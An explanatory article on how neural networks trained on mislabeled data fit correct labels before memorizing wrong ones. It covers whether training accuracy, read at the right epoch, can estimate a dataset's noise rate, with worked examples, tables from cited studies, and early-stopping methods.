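# The memorization effect in networks trained on noisy labels, and training accuracy as a measure of a dataset's label quality

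## Noisy labels, training accuracy and memorization

The memorization effect is the tendency of a neural network trained on partly mislabeled data to fit the correct labels before the wrong ones. Wrong labels are common in data labeled cheaply, through web searches or by paid crowd workers, and checking them by hand is slow. If the order of fitting measurably affects the network's accuracy during training, that accuracy could be used to estimate a dataset's label quality without checking each label by hand.

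### Training a classifier

In supervised classification, a classifier learns from examples, each an input with a label, to assign inputs to classes from a fixed list. A dataset might contain 1,000 photographs, 100 from each of ten classes such as cats, dogs and trucks. Each photograph has a true label, the class it belongs to, and an observed label, the class recorded in the dataset. If the two differ for 200 photographs, the noise rate *r*, the fraction of examples whose observed label is wrong, is 0.2. Whoever trains the classifier sees only the observed labels and doesn't know which are wrong or how many.

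For each photograph, the network outputs ten class probabilities that sum to one, and it predicts the class with the highest. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the observed label. An untrained network that gives every class a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. The loss falls to about 0.11 when the observed label's probability is 0.9 and rises to 4.61 when it is 0.01.

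Training lowers the average of this loss over the whole dataset. It uses gradient descent, which calculates whether raising or lowering each of the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) would reduce the loss, then moves all the weights a small step in those directions. In practice, each step uses a small batch of examples. An epoch is one full pass through the dataset, which takes 20 steps for the 1,000 photographs with batches of 50. Image classifiers commonly train for tens or hundreds of epochs.

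The loss does not distinguish correct labels from wrong ones. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) show in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* that each example enters the gradient through the difference **p** − **y**, where **p** is the list of predicted probabilities and **y** has a 1 at the observed label and 0 everywhere else. For example, a photograph of a cat may have the observed label "dog" while the network gives a probability of 0.8 to cat and 0.1 to dog. The difference is then +0.8 for cat and −0.9 for dog, so the gradient step lowers the score for cat and raises the score for dog. A correctly labelled photograph of a cat has the opposite effect.

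Training accuracy *A* is the fraction of training examples on which the network predicts the observed label, whether or not that label is correct. Because 200 of the 1,000 photographs have wrong labels, a network that classified every photograph correctly would have a training accuracy of only 0.8, and one with a training accuracy of 1.0 would misclassify those 200. Test accuracy is the same fraction on separate examples not used in training, preferably ones with verified labels. It would reveal the damage that wrong labels do, but it requires a verified set, which the owner of a doubtful dataset often doesn't have.

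### Where the wrong labels land

The noise rate counts wrong labels without describing them. The fuller description is the noise transition matrix *T*, whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that an example of true class *i* has observed label *j*:

$$T_{ij} = P(\text{observed label} = j \mid \text{true label} = i)$$

Each row sums to one, and the diagonal holds the share of correct labels in each class. When the classes are the same size, *r* is one minus the average of the diagonal.

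Researchers mostly work with two artificial versions, which they create by taking a clean dataset and corrupting it on purpose. Symmetric noise spreads the wrong labels evenly over all the other classes. With *K* classes,

$$T_{\text{symmetric}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1-r & \frac{r}{K-1} & \cdots & \frac{r}{K-1} \\ \frac{r}{K-1} & 1-r & \cdots & \frac{r}{K-1} \\ \vdots & \vdots & \ddots & \vdots \\ \frac{r}{K-1} & \frac{r}{K-1} & \cdots & 1-r \end{pmatrix}$$

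Pair-flip noise sends all the wrong labels of a class to one particular other class, as a stand-in for annotators who confuse two similar things:

$$T_{\text{pair-flip}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1-r & r & 0 & \cdots & 0 \\ 0 & 1-r & r & \cdots & 0 \\ \vdots & & \ddots & \ddots & \vdots \\ 0 & 0 & \cdots & 1-r & r \\ r & 0 & \cdots & 0 & 1-r \end{pmatrix}$$

In the running example, symmetric noise leaves 80 of the 100 cats labeled "cat" and spreads the other 20 over nine classes, about two in each. Pair-flip noise labels all 20 as, say, "dog". The noise rate is 0.2 in both cases, but pair-flip noise is much harder to learn from because the wrong labels all name the same class. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) compares the two types of noise for five classes. With 45% pair-flip noise, 55% of a class's examples keep the true label and 45% get the same wrong one, a margin of 10 points.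 With 50% symmetric noise, 50% keep the true label and each wrong label gets 12.5%, a margin of 37.5 points. When pair-flip noise exceeds 50%, the wrong label is in the majority, and no method can learn the true class without a further assumption.

The term "symmetric" noise is ambiguous. Some experimenters redraw the selected labels from all *K* classes, including the true class, so some of the "corrupted" labels are still correct. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (Baygorrea and Gomes, 2026) lists the conventions side by side and gives the real noise rate as about ρ(*K*−1)/*K* when a fraction ρ of the examples gets a redrawn label. With *K* = 10, redrawing 200 of the 1,000 labels this way yields about 180 wrong ones, a noise rate of 0.18. The difference hardly matters for training a robust network, but it matters a good deal for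 measuring *r*.

Real annotators' errors depend on the individual example as well as its class, so neither matrix describes them. This is called instance-dependent noise, and it makes *T* a function of the input. For example, a blurry X-ray is more likely to be misdiagnosed than a sharp one (*Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, 2026). *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) produces such errors deliberately by degrading images. Lowering the contrast of a dog photograph hides the fur and snout, leaving a silhouette that could pass for a black cat. Suppose 20 of the 100 dogs in the running example are labeled "cat". If an experimenter picked the 20 at random, nothing in the pictures distinguishes them from the other 80. But if they are the 20 darkest pictures, the wrong labels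 follow a pattern that a network can learn, even though the matrix averaged over the class is identical.

*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) provides the best-known measurement of human label noise. The team paid crowd workers to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, with three workers for each image. A single worker's labels had a noise rate of about 18%. Taking a majority vote of the three reduced the rate to 9.03%, while choosing a wrong label wherever any worker had given one raised it to 40.21%. Workers confused trucks and automobiles at rates of roughly 25 to 30%, far more than any other pair, while errors between unrelated classes were rare and fairly even. In CIFAR-100, the 100-class version, the most frequent label for streetcars, shrews and pine trees was wrong. Some of those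 images also fit more than one class, so the "true label", and therefore *r*, is a little less definite than the formulas imply.

### Networks can fit random labels

If networks could not fit wrong labels, final training accuracy would measure label quality, since the shortfall would show how many labels are wrong. One might expect networks to fail at this because wrong labels have no sensible relation to the images. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) traces this expectation to classical learning theory. If networks could effectively represent only simple rules, random labels would produce a high training error.

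Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested the expectation and found it false. They trained several standard image networks twice with the same settings, once on the original labels and once with every label replaced by a random one. The runs below used no weight decay, dropout or data augmentation, the common techniques for keeping a network from fitting its training set too closely. ImageNet contains 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes.

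| Network and dataset | Training accuracy, original labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, original labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 85.75% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 99.82% | 76.07% | 9.86% |
| One-hidden-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 99.34% | 50.51% | 10.61% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.53% | 95.20% | 59.80% | 0.11% |

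Test accuracy fell to the level of guessing, but training accuracy barely changed. The small Inception network reached 100% training accuracy on randomly drawn labels, about nine in ten of which would be wrong by chance. The networks could even fit images made of random pixels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that small networks have enough capacity to do this, since a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can reproduce any labelling of *n* examples that have *d* input numbers each. For 1,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, that is 5,072 weights, compared with 1.6 million in the Inception network in the table.

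The result is limited to networks that are large for their dataset and train for long enough, and AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge on random labels. But even with a regularizer, final training accuracy is not a usable measure of label quality. On ImageNet, with weight decay as the only regularizer, Inception V3 ended at 90.60% training accuracy with the original, carefully curated labels and 87.81% with random ones. Changes in the training settings shift training accuracy by more than this difference.

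Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with varying proportions of random labels, from none to all. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level, but took longer when more of the labels were random. Training time may therefore be a better measure of label quality than final training accuracy.

### What memorization means here

To follow the fitting over time, it helps to split training accuracy in two. Clean-subset accuracy *a* is the fraction of correctly labelled examples on which the network predicts the observed label. The memorized fraction *M* is the fraction of wrongly labelled examples on which the network predicts the wrong label recorded for them. Every example belongs to one group or the other, so

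$$A = (1-r)\,a + r\,M$$

If the network's predictions in the running example match 760 of the 800 correct labels and 10 of the 200 wrong ones at some epoch, then *a* = 0.95, *M* = 0.05 and *A* = 0.77. At the end of a run like those of Zhang and colleagues, *a*, *M* and *A* are all 1, and *A* no longer depends on *r*.

The split follows Liu and colleagues, who trained a network on CIFAR-10 after flipping 40% of the labels at random. They sorted its predictions on the wrongly labelled images into three groups: the true class, the wrong observed label, and any other class. Only the wrong observed label counts towards *M*, so a network can have a low *M* without recognizing the true classes. *M* can also be above zero when the network hasn't memorized anything. An untrained network picks the wrong label about one time in ten by chance. Under pair-flip noise, a network that mistakes 15% of all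 cats for dogs will match the wrong label on about 15% of the cats labelled "dog". Baygorrea and Gomes define the chance level of *M* as the value it would have if predictions did not depend on which examples had wrong labels, and they correct for it with (*M* − *M*<sub>chance</sub>)/(1 − *M*<sub>chance</sub>).

Other researchers use "memorization" differently, and some use it loosely. In *Memorization in deep learning*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) complain that many papers treat the word as a synonym for "learning" or "fitting". Two of the other meanings are common enough to cause confusion.

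In work on language models, memorization usually means that a model has stored training text closely enough to reproduce it. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. Most models had not memorized most of the books, but the researchers could extract nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Llama 3.1 70B, starting from the book's first few words. This kind of memorization involves no wrong labels, and the stored text may be accurate. Chance matches also complicate its measurement. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, had OLMo 2 32B generate the next ten tokens (words or word fragments) of Wikipedia passages. It reproduced passages outside its training data about 24% as often as passages inside it, because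 the wording was predictable.

The other meaning comes from Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, who ask what difference a single example makes to the network's prediction on that same example. For a training procedure 𝒜, a dataset *S* and example *i* with input *x<sub>i</sub>* and observed label *y<sub>i</sub>*, the leave-one-out score is

$$\text{mem}(i) = P_{h \sim \mathcal{A}(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] \;-\; P_{h \sim \mathcal{A}(S \setminus i)}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

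where *h* is a trained network and the probability runs over the randomness of training. Suppose networks that train on a cat photograph wrongly labelled "dog" answer "dog" 98% of the time, and networks that never saw it do so 3% of the time. Its score is 0.95. An ordinary, correctly labelled cat scores close to zero, since the other cats suffice to classify it.

The score and *M* can differ in both directions. A correctly labelled but very unusual photograph may score high while contributing nothing to *M*. On ImageNet, about 32% of examples scored 0.3 or more, and Feldman and Zhang found both atypical and mislabelled images among the high scorers. Conversely, if all the dark dogs have the label "cat", a network may classify one of them as a cat without having trained on it. That picture counts fully towards *M* but scores near zero. The score also takes more computation. Even with a shortcut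 that trains on random 70% subsets, Feldman and Zhang needed 2,000 networks for ImageNet, whereas *M* takes a single training run, provided someone knows which labels are wrong.

That proviso is the practical difficulty. Experimenters who corrupt a clean dataset themselves can compute *r*, *a* and *M* at every epoch. Someone given an unfamiliar source (a dataset, hospital, device or annotator whose examples share an origin) can observe only *A*, which leaves one equation with three unknowns. By the end of training, *A* approaches 1 whatever *r* was, so the equation is useless. Earlier, while *a* and *M* are still far apart, *A* does depend on *r*. The question is whether the path of training accuracy can be used to estimate how many labels in a source are wrong, or at least to tell which of two sources has more wrong labels.

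## How training accuracy follows the noise rate

### The first evidence for two phases

Zhang and colleagues showed that networks can fit random labels, which left open whether networks also store every example separately when they train on real data. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) tested this in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, using CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a dataset with 60,000 small training images of handwritten digits. They compared the real data with two corrupted versions, one with random labels on real images and one with real labels on random pixels.

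In one experiment, researchers trained a network for a single epoch from 100 different random starting points and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. If the network stored examples one by one, all of them should be about equally hard. But on real data, the network got many images right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. With random pixels, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce. With random labels, they were larger than that but still much smaller than on real data.

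Arpit and colleagues gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training examples, then tracked accuracy on both the training set and a validation set held out to monitor training. Validation accuracy peaked while training accuracy was still low, then fell as training accuracy kept rising. They concluded that the network learns the general patterns first and fits the noise afterwards. They also counted the validation images whose predicted class could be flipped by changing each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is too little for a person to notice. The count grew sharply once the network began to fit the noise, because fitting the random labels required more complex boundaries between the classes.

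A peak in validation accuracy doesn't show which training labels the network is fitting then. Liu and colleagues measured this directly with separate counts on CIFAR-10, with 40% of the labels flipped. Their network, a ResNet-34, first learned to predict the true class, even for many of the images with wrong labels. Later it switched to the wrong labels on those same images. The early-learning phase is the period when the memorized fraction *M* stays near zero, and the memorization phase is the later period when it rises. Liu and colleagues attribute this order to the correctly labelled majority, whose gradients dominate early in training.

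When a network correctly classifies a mislabelled image of a cat during the early-learning phase, the prediction counts as an error because *A* compares predictions with observed labels. These errors link training accuracy to the noise rate.

### From accuracy to an estimate

The identity *A* = (1 − *r*)*a* + *rM* can be rearranged as

$$A = a - r\,(a - M)$$

so the gap *a* − *M* determines how strongly training accuracy responds to the noise rate. When the network has fitted nearly all the correct labels and hardly any wrong ones, the gap is close to 1, *A* is close to 1 − *r*, and 1 − *A* estimates *r*. For the 1,000 photographs with 200 wrong labels, *A* would be 0.8 and the estimate 0.2. By the end of training the gap has closed. In between, the estimate has an error of

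$$(1 - A) - r = (1-r)(1-a) - rM$$

The first term counts correct labels that the network has not fitted, which make the dataset look worse than it is. The second counts wrong labels that it has memorized, which make the dataset look better.

Baygorrea and Gomes provide a clean test of the estimate. They trained a small fully connected network (two hidden layers of 512 units each) on MNIST for 200 epochs, with ten runs at each noise rate. Their symmetric noise never redraws the true class, so the nominal rate is the real *r*. The table shows the averages, 1 − *A* calculated from them, and, in the last two columns, the epochs at which *M* reached 0.1 and 0.5.

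| True *r* | *A*, epoch 5 | 1 − *A*, epoch 5 | *A*, epoch 200 | 1 − *A*, epoch 200 | *M* = 0.1 at epoch | *M* = 0.5 at epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.790 | 0.210 | 0.992 | 0.008 | 11.0 | 18.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.591 | 0.409 | 0.987 | 0.013 | 12.0 | 20.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.393 | 0.607 | 0.979 | 0.021 | 11.8 | 20.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.963 | 0.037 | 10.3 | 23.2 |

At every noise rate, the estimate at epoch 5 is within about one percentage point of the true value. At epoch 200, the same calculation gives an estimate of 3.7% for a dataset in which 80% of the labels are wrong.

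The exact match at *r* = 0.8 is partly luck. At epoch 5 the network predicted the true class for 96.3% of the wrongly labelled images at *r* = 0.2 but only 82.8% at *r* = 0.8, so at the higher noise rate it had probably not fitted all the correct labels either. Baygorrea and Gomes report that *M* was at most 0.03. If it was 0.03, then *a* must have been 0.88, and the two error terms, 0.2 × 0.12 and 0.8 × 0.03, both equal 0.024 and cancel.

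The epoch-200 estimates, which range from 0.8% to 3.7%, still rank the four datasets correctly, so they identify the noisiest one even though they are useless for measuring *r*. Unlike the ranking at epoch 5, this one arises because the noisier datasets take longer to fit, and the differences between the estimates would shrink towards zero with more training. When Baygorrea and Gomes repeated the runs with another optimizer (the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes), every run reached a training accuracy of at least 99.9%.

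The timing of memorization in these runs hardly depended on the noise rate. *M* passed 0.1 at epochs 10 to 12 and 0.5 at epochs 18 to 23. Accuracy on test images with correct labels peaked earlier, at epochs 3 to 6 on average. *A* can therefore be used directly as an estimate of the share of correct labels for perhaps six of the 200 epochs. After that, the error grows quickly. At *M* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.4, a network that had fitted all the correct labels would have a training accuracy of 0.8, and half of the wrong labels would go undetected.

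MNIST is also an easy case, because a network recognizes nearly all the digits within a few epochs. Lin and Bradic (2021), in *Learning to Combat Noisy Labels via Classification Margins*, tracked *M* on a harder problem, telling cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise. Test accuracy improved until about epoch 20, stayed level until about epoch 40 and then fell. *M* reached its minimum around epoch 20, stayed near it for roughly ten epochs, and then began to climb while test accuracy was still level. With only two classes, a network that mistakes the true class of a wrongly labelled image predicts its observed label, so *M* can't reach zero until the network stops confusing cats with dogs. A network that misclassifies 15% of the images has *a* = 0.85 and *M* = 0.15 before it has memorized anything. *A* is then 0.71, which gives an estimated noise rate of 0.29 when the true rate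 is 0.2.

### When to read the curve

Someone who can't compute *M* needs another signal for when to read *A*. Most research on such signals is about early stopping, which means ending training at the epoch when the network classifies new examples best, so researchers judge a signal by the test accuracy at the chosen epoch. Estimating *r* accurately is a slightly different goal, but in the MNIST runs the best epochs for the two goals nearly coincided, since test accuracy peaked before *M* had risen much.

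One signal is how often the network changes its mind. Label Wave, a method from Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, counts the training examples whose predicted class differs from the one at the previous epoch:

$$PC_t = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\hat{y}_i^{\,t} \neq \hat{y}_i^{\,t-1}\right]$$

Here *n* is the number of training examples and *ŷ<sub>i</sub><sup>t</sup>* is the predicted class of example *i* after epoch *t*. The count falls while the network settles on the true classes, rises when it starts to fit wrong labels, and falls again once it has memorized most of them. Label Wave averages the count over the last few epochs to remove jitter, waits a set number of epochs (the "patience") to make sure no lower value follows, and selects the first minimum.

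The second rise is larger than the wrong labels alone would produce. Yuan and colleagues found that after the minimum, the network could no longer predict the correct label for eight epochs in a row on more than half of the correctly labelled examples. Fitting the wrong labels disturbs predictions on the other examples. *A* is therefore less reliable when measured late in training, both because *a* is unstable and because *M* is rising.

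The minimum was a reliable marker. Across symmetric and instance-dependent noise at rates from 20% to 80%, test accuracy at the epoch Label Wave chose was within one percentage point of the best in the same run. On the set of human labels for CIFAR-10 with about 40% wrong, it was 75.98%, compared with a best of 76.23%.

Another signal comes from held-out examples whose labels nobody has cleaned. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, set aside part of the noisy dataset and stop training when accuracy on that part no longer improves. Earlier methods such as Prestopping, which Hwanjun Song and colleagues proposed in 2019, assume a small set of verified labels. The uncleaned set works because the network never trains on its labels and so can't memorize them. Let *q* be the fraction of held-out examples whose true class the network predicts. Under symmetric noise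 with *K* classes, accuracy on the observed labels is

$$A_{\text{held-out}} = q\left(1 - \frac{rK}{K-1}\right) + \frac{r}{K-1}$$

Accuracy on the noisy labels is a linear function of *q*, the accuracy on the true labels. It rises with *q* as long as the noise rate *r* is below (*K* − 1)/*K*, or 90% for ten classes, so the epoch with the best noisy accuracy also has the best true accuracy. Toner and Storkey checked this on MNIST with 36% symmetric noise, where the line is 0.6*q* + 0.04, and the network stayed almost exactly on it for about 100 epochs.

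The line also suggests a second way to estimate *r*. A perfect classifier would score 0.64 on those held-out labels, which is 1 − *r*. An imperfect one scores less, whether it has trained too little or memorized too much. Apart from sampling error, one minus the held-out accuracy can therefore only overestimate the noise rate, and the best epoch gives the closest value. An estimate from training accuracy can be too high or too low. Holding out labels leaves fewer examples for training, and the argument requires symmetric noise.

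Accuracy on noisy held-out labels is a more reliable guide to when to stop training than theory guarantees. Toner and Storkey prove that the guarantee applies only to symmetric noise. When they fitted decision trees of increasing depth to data with 42% pair-flip noise, the depth with the best noisy accuracy had a true accuracy 18% below the best available. On the same data, however, a neural network's noisy and true accuracy peaked almost together. Across ten noisy datasets and six loss functions, stopping on noisy labels did as well as stopping on clean ones in 93% of cases, within the uncertainty of three runs. On MNIST with symmetric noise and cross-entropy loss, the final test accuracy was 88.4% with noisy held-out labels, 88.3% with clean ones and 34.2% without early stopping.

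Accuracy on noisy labels becomes an unreliable signal for when to stop training if the noise is so heavy that the most common observed label for a class is no longer the true one. On CIFAR-10 with asymmetric noise, training to the end beat early stopping with all six loss functions. It also beat early stopping based on clean labels, so the noisy labels were not the cause. The more likely cause is the patience setting, which ended training after ten epochs without improvement.

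Baygorrea and Gomes tried both signals on their MNIST runs. The table shows how many percentage points of test accuracy each rule lost compared with the best epoch, averaged over ten runs.

| Stopping rule | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.4 | *r* = 0.6 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last epoch (200) | 0.2 | 12.0 | 30.8 | 52.0 | 66.3 |
| Training loss stops falling | 0.8 | 12.1 | 28.9 | 50.2 | 65.1 |
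| Label Wave, no averaging | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Label Wave, three-epoch average | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| 5,000 held-out noisy labels | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 500 held-out noisy labels | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3.8 |

Without averaging, Label Wave typically chose epochs 4 to 6, where the table of training accuracies shows that 1 − *A* is a good estimate. Averaging delays the choice by an epoch or two, which is harmless at moderate noise rates but makes the estimate noticeably worse at *r* = 0.8, where even a small *M* involves many examples. On the clean dataset there is no memorization to cause a second rise, so the choice depended on the patience setting. Label Wave chose epoch 12, 19 or 37 for a patience of 3, 5 or 10. This does not harm the estimate of *r*, because with no wrong labels to memorize, *A* rises towards 1 and 1 − *A* approaches the correct value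 of zero.

Waiting for the training loss to level off seems natural but fails badly, because with cross-entropy the loss goes on falling throughout memorization. A different loss function can produce a usable plateau. Ziyin and colleagues, in *Learning Not to Learn in the Presence of Noisy Labels* (2020), used the gambler's loss, which gives the network an extra output for abstaining and a parameter λ that sets how attractive abstention is. On MNIST with half the labels wrong, the training loss fell quickly, levelled off, and then declined slowly as the network memorized. During the plateau it was about 0.5 on correctly labelled examples and 2.5 on wrongly labelled ones. Ziyin and colleagues derive the height of the plateau as

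$$\ell^* = -(1-r)\ln(1-r) - r\ln r + r\ln(\lambda - 1)$$

With λ = 9.99, the formula predicts a loss plateau of 0.94 for *r* = 0.2 and 1.79 for *r* = 0.5. Training stops when the loss reaches the predicted height. At *r* = 0.5 this took 18 epochs on average and gave a test accuracy of 98.0%. But the prediction requires *r*, which someone judging an unfamiliar dataset doesn't know. They could in principle use the formula to estimate *r* from the plateau, so that a height of 1.79 would imply that half the labels are wrong, provided the plateau is flat enough to recognize without knowing its height in advance.

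*Learning Not to Learn in the Presence of Noisy Labels* also contains the least favourable result for held-out data. With 6,000 images set aside, the validation rule stopped training only after 115 epochs on average at *r* = 0.5, with a test accuracy of 79.7%. Ziyin and colleagues suspect that the validation set was too small to give a steady signal. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the results of Baygorrea and Gomes, who needed only 500 images at similar noise rates. The details of the stopping rule may matter more than the size of the set.

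### Learning rate, optimizer and model size

The same epoch, such as epoch 5, can fall in different phases under different training settings. The learning rate, which scales the size of each gradient step, has one of the strongest effects on when the phases occur. Many training schedules cut it sharply partway through. Lin and Bradic did so at epoch 75, and the network then memorized many more wrong labels. The safe time to read *A* is therefore before the first cut, even if validation accuracy has been level for a while.

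Baygorrea and Gomes varied the optimizer and the learning-rate schedule while keeping the network the same. Their main runs used Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, with a constant learning rate. None of the runs with noisy labels reached 99.9% training accuracy within 200 epochs. With gradient descent plus momentum, all of them did, and the typical run needed 113 to 122 epochs with noisy labels and 18 with clean ones. When Adam's learning rate shrank along a cosine curve, runs reached 99.9% at noise rates up to 0.6. The stopping signals shifted as the timing of the training phases changed. One of these signals, Label Wave, used without averaging, lost a mean of only 0.3 to 0.4 points of test accuracy across the four noise rates under each of these settings. Such a signal is a better guide to when to stop training than an epoch number copied from another experiment.

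Some techniques lengthen the early-learning phase. Arpit and colleagues compared several regularizers on CIFAR-10 and found that dropout, which switches off random units during training, best limited the fit to random labels without reducing validation accuracy on real data. The gambler's loss has a similar effect. On MNIST with *r* = 0.8, training accuracy ended at about 30% with the gambler's loss and 100% with cross-entropy. Estimating the noise rate from the final training accuracy would therefore give about 0.7 with the gambler's loss, which is ten points too low but much closer than the estimate of zero with cross-entropy.

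The effect of model size is less certain. Arpit and colleagues found that networks with more hidden units reach 100% training accuracy in fewer epochs, that larger datasets take longer, and that noise in the data strengthens both effects. This would mean a shorter window for big networks on small datasets. However, they used datasets in which random pixels replaced some of the images, and the results may differ for real images with wrong labels.

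Yuan and colleagues tested Label Wave on ResNets with 18, 34, 50 and 101 layers, and it came within about half a percentage point of the best test accuracy each time. The best accuracy was 79 to 80% for the first three networks and 77.4% for the deepest. So a minimum in prediction changes also occurs in networks larger than the one in the MNIST study, although ResNet-101 is still small by 2026 standards.

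Their other comparisons are more worrying for anyone estimating *r*. The best test accuracy was 66.1% for DenseNet-121 and 57.2% for Inception-v3. Reducing the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 lowered the best test accuracy from 80.1% to 72.6%. The right moment to stop training is easy to find in all these runs, but the networks still misclassify a large share of images at that point. If a network predicts the true class for 80% of the training images in both groups, and *r* is 0.4 with ten classes, then *A* is 0.49 and the estimate of *r* is 0.51. At 57%, the estimate would be 0.64. Accuracy is often higher on training images than on test images, so these figures may exaggerate the error, but the estimate would still be too high. The same dataset can appear to have very different noise rates depending on the network trained on it.

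### Sampling error and bias

Suppose a hospital supplies 1,000 labelled scans and mislabels 5% of its scans in the long run. Even a perfect count of the wrong labels in this batch would not give exactly 50. The standard error of the observed fraction is

$$\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{1000}} \approx 0.0069$$

or about 0.7 percentage points. About 95% of such batches would contain between 36 and 64 wrong labels. With 50,000 scans the standard error falls to 0.1 points. If the aim is only to describe the batch in hand, this error disappears, because the fraction of wrong labels in the batch is a fixed number.

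The bias from an imperfect *a* or *M* is usually larger than the sampling error, and more data from the same source don't reduce it. If the network has fitted 98% of the correct labels and memorized none of the wrong ones, the estimate for the hospital is 6.9%, which is 1.9 points too high and nearly three times the standard error. At *a* = 0.9 the estimate is 14.5%. The MNIST runs show a smaller bias of the same kind. Baygorrea and Gomes corrupted a fixed fraction of the labels in each class, so sampling error can't account for the extra percentage point in the estimate at *r* = 0.2.

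Bias matters most for datasets with few errors, which are often those people hope to certify as good. At *r* = 0.05 there are 19 correct labels for every wrong one, and a network that misses one in 19 of the correct labels doubles the estimate. *A* falls by the same amount whether a label the network misses is wrong or is correct but hard to learn.

Training accuracy is more reliable for comparing the noise rates of two sources than for estimating either one. If the sources have noise rates *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> but the same *a* and *M*, their training accuracies differ by (*r*<sub>2</sub> − *r*<sub>1</sub>)(*a* − *M*). Suppose two hospitals have noise rates of 5% and 10% and 1,000 scans each, and the network has *a* = 0.9 and *M* = 0. The estimated noise rates are 14.5% and 19%. Both are far too high, but their difference of 4.5 points is close to the true difference of 5 and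 about 2.7 times its standard error of 1.7 points. The ranking is therefore fairly reliable, as long as one hospital's scans are no harder to classify than the other's.

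## Why networks fit correct labels first

The loss is computed the same way for correct and wrong labels, so networks can only fit correct labels first because of how the gradients from different examples combine. Each training step sums the gradients from many examples. A weight change that lowers the loss on one photograph of a cat labelled "cat" usually lowers it on the others too, so the gradients from correct labels add up. When wrong labels are scattered over "dog", "truck" and the other classes, their gradients have much less in common and largely cancel.

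### How gradients add up

Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, turned this idea into a general hypothesis about why gradient descent finds patterns. Suppose each example's gradient has two parts of equal length, a shared part that is the same for all similar examples and a private part at right angles to all the others. Over 100 similar examples, the shared parts add up to 100 times the length of one part, while the private parts add up to only √100 = 10 times that length. To first order, the loss falls in proportion to the square of the gradient's length, so the shared direction contributes 100 times as much to the fall as all the private directions together.

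Chatterjee looked for this in a network with one hidden layer trained on MNIST, after shuffling the labels of 25%, 50% or 75% of the images, which made about 22.5%, 45% and 67.5% of all labels wrong. At the two lower rates, correctly labelled images accounted for most of the fall in the loss at first, and wrongly labelled images accounted for most of it once the network had fitted the others. This crossover disappeared when Chatterjee tagged images as "correct" or "wrong" at random. There was no crossover at the highest rate, because there were so many wrongly labelled images that their weak gradients together outweighed the others from the start. The measurement used only 400 images and 600 weights, and the difference per image between correct and wrong labels at the highest rate was suggestive at best. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) supports the same account by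 measuring gradient alignment directly, and found that gradients aligned better for correctly labelled examples than for wrongly labelled ones.

### The count for one class

For a single class, the size of the advantage can be found by counting labels. Suppose 40 of 100 cat photographs have wrong labels, and an untrained network gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1. Suppose also, for now, that the photographs are so alike that any weight change affects all of them equally. Because the gradient depends on **p** − **y**, each photograph raises the score of its observed label by 0.9 units and lowers every other score by 0.1.

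The score for "cat" then rises by 60 × 0.9 − 40 × 0.1 = 50. Under symmetric noise, each wrong class is the label on about 4.4 photographs, and its score falls by about 5.6. Under pair-flip noise, all 40 wrong labels are "dog", and the score for "dog" rises by 40 × 0.9 − 60 × 0.1 = 30. Averaged over the 100 photographs, "cat" gains 0.56 more than each wrong class under symmetric noise, but only 0.20 more than "dog" under pair-flip noise.

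The probabilities drop out of these differences, which leaves the margin that Han and colleagues used to compare the two kinds of noise, the share of correct labels minus the share of the most common wrong one:

$$m_{\text{symmetric}} = (1-r) - \frac{r}{K-1} = 1 - \frac{rK}{K-1}, \qquad m_{\text{pair-flip}} = (1-r) - r = 1-2r$$

| Noise rate *r* | Margin, symmetric noise, ten classes | Margin, pair-flip noise |
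|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | −0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0 | −0.80 |

The symmetric margin falls to zero at *r* = (*K* − 1)/*K*, which is 90% for ten classes, and the pair-flip margin falls to zero at 50%. Above those rates, the early gradients favour a wrong class. With only two classes, the two kinds of noise are the same, and both margins are 1 − 2*r*.

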